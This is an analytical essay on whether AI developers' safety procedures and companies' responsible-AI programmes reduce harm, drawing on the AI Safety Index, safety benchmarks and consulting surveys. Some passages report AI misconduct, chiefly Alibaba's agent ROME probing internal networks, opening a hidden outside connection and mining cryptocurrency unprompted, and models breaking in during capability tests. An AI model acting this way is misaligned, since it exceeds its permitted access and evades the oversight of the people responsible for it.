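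Developers could avoid much of this by publishing results on shared tests, but they rarely do. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, checked what the developers of seven leading models had reported. Almost all gave results on common tests of ability, such as mathematics and coding. On nine shared benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, most of the 63 possible results were missing. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of these benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks.

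Stanford HAI points out that these developers do test for safety internally, so an empty entry isn't evidence of neglect, but it does prevent outsiders from comparing the results. Published scores are hard to interpret too, because companies are more likely to publish favourable ones.

Fuller reporting would help only if the shared tests could still distinguish between models. On HELM Safety, a set of standard safety tests that outsiders run on many companies' models, most models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. Stanford HAI doubts that the tests are fine-grained enough to show meaningful differences at that level. Anyone who grades companies by benchmark scores therefore has only a few voluntary results on some tests and nearly identical results on others.

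## Company grades and model safety in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers on their safety procedures and on how their models behave, so it offers a rough test of whether companies with better procedures have safer models. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and in 2023 it called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Summer 2026 edition of the index, published in July, is the fourth.

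The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to June 3, 2026. They used the companies' own documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. A panel of seven reviewers, mostly academics who work on AI or its governance, then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew well and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

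Anthropic came first with a C+ overall, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the domains relate most directly to whether procedures make models safer.

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, the effort testers made to draw those capabilities out, trials of whether a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws |
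| Safety Frameworks | How the company identifies risks, sets thresholds for them, reduces them and assigns responsibility |
| Current Harms | Four sets of benchmarks, protection against retraining that removes safeguards, watermarks, user privacy, incidents and the company's response, military use |

The other three domains cover plans for extreme future risks, governance and whistleblowing, and openness.

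### What the companies did to earn their grades

The next table gives the published grades. Its last two columns rank the companies from best to worst, and companies with the same grade each receive the average of the places they occupy.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Current Harms | Rank, Risk Assessment | Rank, Current Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | 2 | 1 |
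| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | 2 | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | 2 | 2.5 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- | 4 | 6.5 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | C- | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | C- | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| xAI | D- | D | F | 5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | 7.5 | 8.5 |

In Risk Assessment, the three leaders had published tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, and had brought in outside testers. Meta had done much of this but had not tested for manipulation. xAI relied mainly on a few benchmarks and reported nothing on AI research. The institute found almost nothing to assess for the four companies with an F. Z.ai had published a score on a hacking benchmark, but to show its model's ability rather than to check for danger.

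Two of the six indicators in this domain did not separate the companies, because none had run a trial of human "uplift" on the model the institute graded and none had hired independent experts to check its own safety evaluations. The uplift result depends partly on timing, since Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version of its model. Outside testing was also limited at the best companies. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. OpenAI's outside tests finished after its employees were already using the model widely.

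### Criticisms of the safety frameworks

Five of the nine companies have published a frontier safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The reviewers' main complaint is that these documents rarely specify what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

The companies disagree on how bad an outcome the frameworks should prevent. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure. Most of the capability thresholds are also expressed in words rather than numbers, such as "meaningful" assistance to an attacker.

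A numerical threshold does not solve this on its own. xAI has numerical thresholds for some risks, but its framework does not tie them to particular safeguards or release decisions, and one reviewer called them "effectively non-binding". A company also needs to say in advance how it will measure whether it has reached a threshold and what it will do if the result is uncertain, as Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research showed.

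The panel also criticised how the companies divide decision-making power. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' consent, and Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment. Somebody has to make the final decision, so a power to override is not a fault in itself, but it is riskier when nobody outside the company checks how leaders use it. A law passed in Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028 to check whether they follow their frameworks.

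The reviewers' harshest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not stop. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, goes further on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim is stronger than what the frameworks say, since they still require safeguards before release. But promises that lapse when a competitor behaves badly offer the least protection when people would need it most, during a race between companies.

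### Do better procedures go with fewer harms?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The institute does not publish a rank correlation, but readers can calculate one from the letter grades.

The middle rank among nine companies is 5. Anthropic is three places above the middle in Risk Assessment and four above it in Current Harms, so it adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the total. Meta is one place above the middle in the first domain and one and a half below it in the second, so it subtracts 1.5. The nine companies together come to 35.5. To put this on a scale from −1 to 1, divide it by the square root of 53 × 58, where 53 and 58 are the sums of the squared distances from the middle in each domain:

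35.5 ÷ √(53 × 58) = 35.5 ÷ 55.4 = 0.64

Companies with better grades for assessing risk tended to have better grades for harm as well. With only nine companies, however, the correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation as strong as the one observed, in either direction, would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen.

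Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the three leaders and the other six companies. Among those six, the correlation is about −0.35. Z.ai and Alibaba failed on Risk Assessment but had the best harm grades of the six, while xAI had the second-best risk assessment and failed on harms. The index therefore gives no support for a link between the two grades once the leaders are set aside, though six companies are far too few for the negative correlation to suggest that testing makes models worse.

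The result also depends on whether xAI is included. Excluding it raises the correlation across the other eight companies to 0.76, which is just statistically significant. xAI failed on Current Harms largely because of Grok's sexualised images.

The grades for Safety Frameworks agree somewhat better with those for Current Harms. The correlation is 0.74 across all nine companies, which passes the threshold, but only 0.06 across the six below the top three.

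Even a strong correlation between these grades would be hard to interpret, because they are not independent. The same panel gave both, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company's testing may be more forgiving about its incidents. The grading scale for Risk Assessment makes this worse. It is meant to cover procedures, but a C also requires that "serious harms" be "mostly controlled", and an F refers to "uncontrolled" harm. A reviewer who follows the scale will therefore count harm in both grades.

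Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are benchmark results, but others concern policies, such as whether the company trains on users' conversations by default. The military indicator depends heavily on a reviewer's views about which uses are acceptable.

### The same comparison with benchmark scores

The benchmark scores behind the grades provide a cleaner comparison, because the panel had no influence on them. The four sets in the institute's appendix include Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR. HELM Safety covers jailbreaks, discrimination and other common problems. HELM AIR measures how often a model properly refuses, using 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies. Another set, TrustLLM, covers truthfulness, fairness and privacy as well as safety.

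The fourth set comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its six tests measure, among other things, whether a model lies under pressure, is overconfident, or gives in to attacks on an AI agent. The Center chose traits that do not automatically improve as models become more capable, so a company is less likely to score well just for building a stronger model.

Meta's model has no scores on any of them, which leaves eight companies.

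| Company | Risk Assessment | HELM Safety | HELM AIR | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | D- | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
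| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| **Correlation with Risk Assessment** | | **0.47** | **0.05** | **0.26** | **0.63** |

All four correlations are positive, but none reaches the roughly 0.74 needed for significance with eight companies. The correlations are also not independent, because the same companies appear in each. Mistral comes last in every set, which raises all four correlations.

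The strongest correlation is with the Center's tests, which are designed to separate safety from general ability. This mildly supports the view that procedures matter, but a correlation like this could occasionally appear by chance when several benchmarks are tried on a handful of companies.

Errors in the data make the correlations even less certain, so their exact values deserve little weight. Google's average on HELM Safety leaves out a score of zero on the discrimination test. Leaving it out could be reasonable, because the zero may only mean that the scoring program could not read the model's answers, but including it would cut the correlation from 0.47 to 0.21. On HELM AIR, Google's average of 0.77 must be wrong because it is lower than all four of the scores that make it up. Using the mean of those scores instead raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.19.

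For some companies, the comparison also pairs the procedures for one model with the behaviour of another. For example, the reviewers assessed xAI's testing of Grok 4.1, but the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3. The model versions also differ for Z.ai and Alibaba.

Google DeepMind's and xAI's models have the same averages on HELM Safety and TrustLLM, and xAI's did better on the Center's tests. Yet Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and xAI an F. The difference must come mostly from the other indicators, and the reviewers' comments point to Grok's images. None of the four benchmarks would have revealed that problem, because they mostly test what a model writes, and the problem lay in an image tool that X offered to its users.

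Google also did worse than the other two leaders in a separate test. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's were each broken for under $300.

### Alibaba's good scores and missing tests

Alibaba is the clearest case of a company with weak safety procedures whose model scored well on safety. It got an F for Risk Assessment, having published no tests for dangerous capabilities, no outside testing and no reward programme for finding flaws. But its model had the best score of the eight on HELM Safety and the second best on TrustLLM, and the reviewers called its benchmark performance "stronger than expected".

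One explanation is that Alibaba tests its models thoroughly but doesn't publish the results. Chinese rules require security assessments before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, so Alibaba very probably does some testing. The institute accepts that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. An F for a company that publishes nothing is therefore a fair grade for openness but weak evidence about its safety practices.

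Another explanation is that the two domains concern different dangers. China's binding rules cover matters such as privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, but none explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models. A company can get very good at refusing offensive or illegal requests without checking whether its model could help someone make a weapon. The detailed scores fit this explanation. Alibaba's model scored 0.99 on HarmBench, the jailbreak test within HELM Safety. On the Center's test of hazardous virology questions, where lower is better, it scored 99.5, which implies that it refused almost none of them. Chinese regulation can't fully explain the scores, though, because DeepSeek faces the same national rules and did considerably worse on HELM Safety.

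Alibaba's average on the Center's tests is also inflated. Alibaba has no score for attacks on AI agents, on which most of the other models did badly, so its average covers five tests, while the other models' averages cover six. If only the five tests that all eight models took are counted, Alibaba drops from fifth to seventh.

An incident at Alibaba shows why a missing risk assessment can matter even when a model answers questions well. During training, an experimental agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. A benchmark of chatbot answers would have given no warning of this behaviour. Alibaba's firewall flagged the unusual traffic before its researchers noticed it. The reviewers thought the company had handled the incident properly, and its researchers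 described it in a paper.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Even a much stronger correlation would not show that procedures made the models safer. Rich companies can afford both large testing teams and more safety training, so money could produce good grades in both domains without either causing the other. Money doesn't fully explain the grades, however, because Meta is one of the richest companies in the index and did poorly in both.

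Disclosure may matter more to a company's grade. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit. The survey covered outside testing in particular, and a company that discloses nothing about such testing gets no credit for it.

The index's record of incidents grows with a company's number of users and the attention it gets. ChatGPT has far more users than Mistral's chatbot, so it will probably be the subject of more lawsuits even if conversations with both are equally safe. The index lists incidents without adjusting for usage. It also treats very different events as one kind of evidence. OpenAI's entry includes deaths that families blame on ChatGPT, Mistral's concerns hackers who stole its source code, and Google's includes lawsuits over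 Character.AI, a separate company that Google had helped fund.

Companies that test more may have more incidents to report. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which came to light after the index stopped collecting evidence, happened during the kind of dangerous-capability test that earns credit under Risk Assessment. A company that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents, and one that kept poor records might never have discovered them.

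The reviewers' discretion also adds uncertainty. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see whether a C reflects agreement or an average of a B and a D. Several reviewers have public positions on AI risk, and one founded a group that lobbies for regulation. Experts in this field usually have opinions about it, and that doesn't make their judgements wrong, but a panel with other priorities might have graded the same evidence differently.

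The Future of Life Institute also has its own aims, and in a two-page summary it describes the index as a way of "creating reputational pressure" on companies. Two of the 37 indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Both belong to the domain on openness, so they do not affect the correlations above. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, the two would make up about 3% of the overall score.

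### What the index does well

The index is more useful as a description of companies' procedures than as a test of whether those procedures work. It compares nine companies' practices side by side, which an outsider would need weeks to do. It also makes weaknesses across the industry quick to spot, such as the lack of independent review. The survey discloses facts that companies had not published elsewhere, including the terms on which outside testers work.

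The index's other strength is that the institute publishes the evidence it gave to the reviewers. Readers can see what a grade rests on and disagree with it. They can also find mistakes, some of them embarrassing. For example, the text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the scorecard gives it a C. Alibaba's entry on incidents cites answers to the company survey, although Alibaba never returned it. Most companies' reports on their own programmes do not allow such checks.

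The ranking also attracts publicity. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported both Anthropic's first place and the industry's poor results. It is harder to establish whether publicity changes behaviour. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and doing more tests, but European and American legal deadlines were approaching at the same time.

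The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, so it is possible to track a company over time, which could eventually provide better evidence than comparing nine companies once. The case that procedures matter would be much stronger if a company's risk assessment improved and its models then did better on unchanged tests, while similar companies' models did not. Meta would be the obvious company to start with, but its models would first need to be run on the benchmarks.

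## Programme maturity and incidents in company surveys

The AI Safety Index covers only nine developers, so a single company can change its correlations. Surveys of businesses that use AI cover hundreds or thousands of organisations, many of them more like the bank with its rented chatbot than like OpenAI. Consulting firms run most of these surveys, asking managers how fully their company has implemented responsible AI practices and whether its AI has caused problems.

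The most useful company survey appears in the 2026 AI Index. Stanford HAI ran it with the consulting firm McKinsey in two rounds, so readers can check whether incidents fell as programmes grew. The first round covered more than 750 leaders in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The second ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered about 500 organisations, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Its respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment. The survey has no responses from China.

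McKinsey scores programme maturity on a four-level scale. At level 1 a company has developed basic practices, and at level 2 it is integrating them into its work. At level 3 it has all the necessary practices in place, and at level 4 it runs a comprehensive programme that anticipates problems. The AI Index labels the two survey rounds 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average maturity | 2.0 | 2.3 |
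| Companies without responsible AI policies | 24% | 11% |
| Companies that reported AI incidents | 8% | 8% |
| *Among companies with incidents:* | | |
| 1–2 incidents | 42% | 29% |
| 3–5 incidents | 30% | 50% |
| 6–9 incidents | 13% | 13% |
| 10 or more | 11% | 8% |
| Rated their own response "excellent" or "good" | 67% | 42% |

At first sight, these survey results seem unfavourable to responsible AI programmes. More companies had policies, but the share with incidents stayed the same, and the affected companies seemed to have more incidents each.

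However, very few companies had any incidents. The rounded percentages are consistent with 64 companies in the first round and 38 in the second. If those numbers are right, 19 companies had three to five incidents in each round, and their share rose only because fewer companies gave other answers. The average hardly changed, from about 4.3 incidents per affected company in the first round to 4.4 in the second, if we take the middle of each range and count "10 or more" as 12.

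The steady 8% is also weak evidence that the share stayed the same. With samples of this size, chance could hide a rise or fall of about three percentage points, so the true share could have fallen by a third.

The fall in the share of companies without policies is much too large to be chance, though a different mix of respondents may account for part of it. The rise in maturity is harder to interpret. In the second round McKinsey added a fifth area, the control of AI agents, to the four it had scored before. Companies scored poorly in it, which would have held the average down if McKinsey counted it. For the first round, McKinsey's article gives the United States an average of 2.4, while the AI Index gives North America 2.1, a difference as large as the global rise. Both can be right only if companies elsewhere in North America scored far lower or made up much of the sample.

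### Companies that credit their policies

The share of respondents who said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents rose from 17% in the survey's first round to 25% in the second. Some of this increase came from more companies having policies (89%, up from 76%). Among companies that had them, the share rose from 22% to 28% (17 ÷ 76 and 25 ÷ 89).

Even that smaller rise is hard to reconcile with the other answers. A quarter of respondents credited their policies with fewer incidents, but only 8% reported having any, so at least two-thirds of those who saw an improvement had none to report. A few may have gone from several incidents to zero, but only 8% reported incidents in the first round too, so few companies had any to reduce.

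Most of these respondents probably meant that something would have gone wrong without the policy. They may be right, but a manager who has spent a year introducing a policy is not the best judge of its effect. Respondents more often credited their policies with better business operations (36%) or greater customer trust (30%). Twenty percent saw no significant effect.

### From 8% to 99%

Other surveys give the impression that almost every company has had an AI incident.

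| Survey | Respondents | Question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index and McKinsey, second round | About 500 organisations | Any AI incident that caused harm | 8% |
| McKinsey's general AI survey, 2025 | 1,753 people at organisations that use AI | Any negative consequence in the past year | 51% |
| Infosys, 2025 | 1,502 senior executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | Any of eight kinds of problem in the past two years | 95% |
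| EY, 2025 | 975 top executives at companies with revenue above $1 billion | Any financial loss from AI-related risks | 99% |

The gap exists mainly because the surveys count different things. The AI Index uses the OECD's definition of an incident, which, like NIST's, covers only events that led to harm. *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), a survey by the Indian IT services company Infosys, offered respondents a list that included inaccurate predictions, bias and "lack of explainability". The last was chosen by 30% of respondents, though it is a property of many AI systems rather than an event. In *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, the accounting and consulting firm EY counted losses from breaking AI regulations and from setbacks to sustainability goals.

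McKinsey's results depend heavily on what it asks. It got 8% when it asked about incidents and 51% when it asked about negative consequences. The second figure is from *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), in which inaccuracy was by far the most common complaint. If a chatbot tells a customer the wrong overdraft fee, that is a negative consequence, but many managers would not call it an incident.

Infosys also asked about a longer period. If every company had a 51% chance of a negative consequence each year, regardless of what happened the year before, 76% would have at least one over two years (1 − 0.49²). The extra year can therefore explain only part of the gap.

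Large companies are also more likely to report an incident because they run more AI projects. Those in the Infosys survey had each worked on roughly 75 to 115 over two years, depending on the size of their responsible AI team. If each project had a 3% chance of a problem, 95% of companies with 100 projects would have at least one problem. If better programmes halved that chance to 1.5%, 78% still would. A yes-or-no question about incidents is therefore a poor measure of safety at a large company, because even a big improvement would barely change the answers.

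The answers about damage also look imprecise. Among Infosys's respondents whose companies had suffered damage, 39% rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant a threat to the company's existence. Yet 72% of the companies surveyed, all of which had revenue above $1 billion, had lost less than $1 million over two years. Reputational harm, which the loss figures leave out, may explain some of the high ratings.

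All these firms sell help with managing AI. A high incident figure makes that help seem necessary, and better results at companies with mature programmes make it seem effective. The firms' commercial interest is a reason to read the definitions closely, but not to dismiss the data. Infosys publishes several results that do little to promote its services.

### What counts as a mature programme

The surveys disagree almost as much about maturity. BCG, another consulting firm, surveyed 1,221 people with *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2025 and found that 25% of companies had fully mature programmes. In the same year, fewer than 2% of companies met Infosys's full standard. The samples differ, but the criteria for maturity probably differ more, so maturity ratings are hard to compare across surveys.

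The surveys agree more closely on what companies do first. According to BCG, 85% of respondents were implementing responsible AI in 2025, up from 52% in 2022, but many had concentrated on policies and basic training and had done much less on testing and evaluation. BCG has a commercial interest in this finding, since its article promotes its own automated red-teaming tool, but Infosys found a similar pattern. In its survey, 89% of companies had documented key parts of their AI's development, but only 4% used at least five of seven basic safeguards, such as continuous monitoring, rigorous testing and human oversight.

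Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) measure organisational and operational maturity separately in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, a survey of 1,000 organisations. Organisational maturity covers plans, processes and leadership. Operational maturity is the share of relevant protective measures, including red teaming, that a company has fully put into practice. This design is better than a single score because it can detect policy–practice decoupling, which would appear as a high organisational score and a low operational one.

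The operational score can favour companies that recognise fewer risks, because the researchers asked about protective measures only for the risks that an executive had already called relevant. A company that recognises one risk and takes every listed measure against it scores 100, while a company that recognises six risks and takes half the measures against each scores 50, even though the second company may be much safer. Four of the seven researchers work for the consulting firm Accenture, which advises companies on AI.

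Some links between maturity and good management are partly circular. McKinsey found that companies with specialised AI governance roles, or with internal audit or ethics teams in charge, had an average maturity of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for companies where nobody was clearly responsible. But McKinsey's maturity score includes governance, so better governance raises the score directly.

### Why a better programme can record more incidents

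Suppose a bank has ten AI incidents a year and notices 30% of them, so it records three. It then sets up a programme that halves the true number to five, and with better monitoring, staff notice 90% of those. The bank now records an average of 4.5 incidents a year, 50% more than before, even though it has half as many.

This is detection bias. The recorded number of incidents is the true number multiplied by the share noticed, and a good programme changes both. In the example, the recorded number would have fallen only if the bank had noticed fewer than 60% of incidents after the change. The bias can also make a bad company look good. If the bank later cut its monitoring, and staff again noticed 30% of incidents, it would record 1.5 a year without having become safer.

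The problem gets smaller once detection stops changing. If the bank keeps noticing 90% of incidents and the true number falls from five to four, the recorded number falls from 4.5 to 3.6. The bank could check its detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many its staff find, much as Anthropic ran its monitors on old transcripts of its models' break-ins. None of the surveys adjusts its incident figures for how well companies notice incidents.

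Infosys's results look very much like detection bias. Companies with higher maturity scores had generally experienced five or more types of incident, while those with lower scores had experienced three or fewer. Companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than those with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that larger teams detect and track more problems.

Larger teams also oversee more projects, and adjusting for this reverses the result. Companies with teams of more than 25 people had about 24% more AI projects than those with medium-sized teams and 53% more than those with the smallest. Their losses per project were therefore between 6% and 24% lower than those of companies with smaller teams. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows that comparing total losses without adjusting for the number of projects can easily make a programme look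 harmful.

The 25 companies that met Infosys's full standard were an exception and had fewer types of incident. Infosys concludes that companies find more problems as their programmes mature and eventually learn to prevent them. That is plausible, but 25 companies is a small sample. Infosys's headline claim that leaders have 39% lower incident costs relies on the same 25 companies. It compares the average cost per AI project ($10,700 against $17,600), so a company could lower its average by running many small, harmless projects.

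Infosys reports that incidents at these companies were 18% less severe on average, but better detection alone could lower the average. If a company notices only its two worst incidents, both with a severity of 6, and better monitoring then reveals four minor ones with a severity of 2, the average falls from 6 to 3.3, although nothing has become safer. The leaders' average of 3.9 was also almost the same as the 4.0 of the next group, which met about three-quarters of the standard.

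EY reports the most favourable results. Companies that had defined responsible AI principles reported 30% fewer kinds of harm from AI risks than companies that had not. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had, on average, 4.5 of ten appropriate controls in place, compared with 6.4 for those that had lost $1 million or less. Both results fit the view that programmes reduce harm, and detection bias would tend to make programmes look less effective. But both could also arise because well-run companies are more likely to write principles, install controls and avoid losses.

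### Incidents that lead to programmes

Companies often start to take AI risks seriously because of an embarrassing failure. Suppose a bank's chatbot leaks customers' data in January and the bank hires a responsible AI team in March. A survey the following year that covers the past two years will record the bank as having both a strong programme and a serious incident. The incident led to the programme, but the survey results would look the same if the programme had come first and failed to prevent the incident.

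McKinsey found direct signs that incidents prompt companies to strengthen their programmes. Respondents were more likely to say that their company was managing a particular risk if it had already suffered from that risk. In Infosys's survey, too, companies that had experienced more kinds of incident tended to have more mature programmes. This reverse causation makes programmes look less effective than they are.

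Growing use of AI has a similar effect. The share of organisations using AI in at least one part of their business rose from 78% to 88% in a year, according to *McKinsey report shows AI interest but slow scaling* (Mitchell, 2025). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026, 44% of respondents at organisations using AI said they were expanding it across the whole business, up from 38% a year earlier. If a company doubles its use of AI and cuts the rate of incidents by 30%, it will still have 40% more incidents.

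McKinsey's "high performers", companies that attribute more than 5% of their operating profit to AI, protect themselves against more risks than other companies do. They also report more negative consequences, especially over intellectual property and regulation. They have twice as many uses of AI as other companies, and a senior McKinsey partner thinks they use it in more critical work. These differences may explain the additional problems, so the survey doesn't show that protecting against risks causes them.

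Self-reporting can distort the findings in either direction. In most of these surveys, one person describes both the programme and its results. Someone who runs the programme may want to believe that it works, while a chief executive may never hear about most incidents. Executives may also describe their own controls inaccurately. In EY's survey (2025), all respondents had some responsibility for AI, but only 12% could match the right controls to five AI risks. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

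### Public incident counts

Public databases can include incidents that companies leave out of their survey answers. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. BCG puts the increase at 51%, possibly because the database's editors keep adding cases to earlier years.

The OECD runs a separate monitor that collects incidents automatically from news reports in many languages. In the six months to January 2026 it recorded an average of 326 incidents a month, nearly as many each month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Human editors review each submission to the database, so its records are more reliable, but Stanford HAI warns that the records lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. Microsoft alone opened more than 600 AI safety and security cases in 2025,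 though many proved harmless.

Like Microsoft's case counts, these figures can rise because of more use or more attention, even if responsible AI programmes are working. If use had doubled between 2024 and 2025, a 55% rise in incidents would be a fall of about 22% relative to use. Neither source measures use, so the real rate is unknown.

The incident counts also don't distinguish companies with strong programmes from companies with weak ones, because in many cases the company that suffers did not run the AI. Stanford HAI describes three incidents from 2025. A better release review might have prevented the first, Grok's antisemitic posts. In the second, fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to deceive his fans. In the third, scammers copied the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, probably with AI tools. No responsible AI programme at Joann could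 have stopped the scammers, although safeguards at the companies that made the tools might have.

The databases are more useful for learning what can go wrong. A bank mapping the risks of its chatbot can look up similar systems and write tests based on their failures.

### What a convincing study would need

To find out whether programmes reduce incidents, researchers would have to follow the same companies over time and compare those that introduce a programme with similar companies that have not yet done so. None of these surveys does this. Deng and colleagues found in their review that controlled experiments are also rare in research on responsible AI in companies.

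McKinsey could use repeat respondents to begin checking whether companies that were managing more risks in 2025 had fewer problems a year later. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 552 people who answered both the 2025 and 2026 editions of McKinsey's general AI survey, and used their answers to check a finding about staff numbers. The 2026 edition reports which risks companies manage, but it gives no new figure for negative consequences.

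In the AI Index survey, 36% of respondents said that ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible AI practices. Companies obtain certification to this standard at different times, so researchers could study its effect by comparing each company's incidents before and after certification with those of companies still waiting for theirs. They would need the earlier records because careful companies may be the first to apply. They would also have to check that any change in recorded incidents was not simply the result of better detection.

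Random assignment would be even more convincing. The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat used it to study industrial pollution, and the researchers could measure the results at the plants instead of relying on managers' reports. A similar trial among companies that use AI would have to be large. If 8% of companies have an incident in a year and a programme cuts that to 4%, researchers would need about 550 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many companies as in the second round of the AI Index survey.

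A large company could run a smaller trial on its own products by introducing a new red-teaming procedure for a randomly chosen half of its lower-risk product teams and extending it to the others six months later. Both halves would need the same monitoring throughout, and the people classifying incidents should not know which teams had used the new procedure. Microsoft probably reviews enough products each year to run such a trial.
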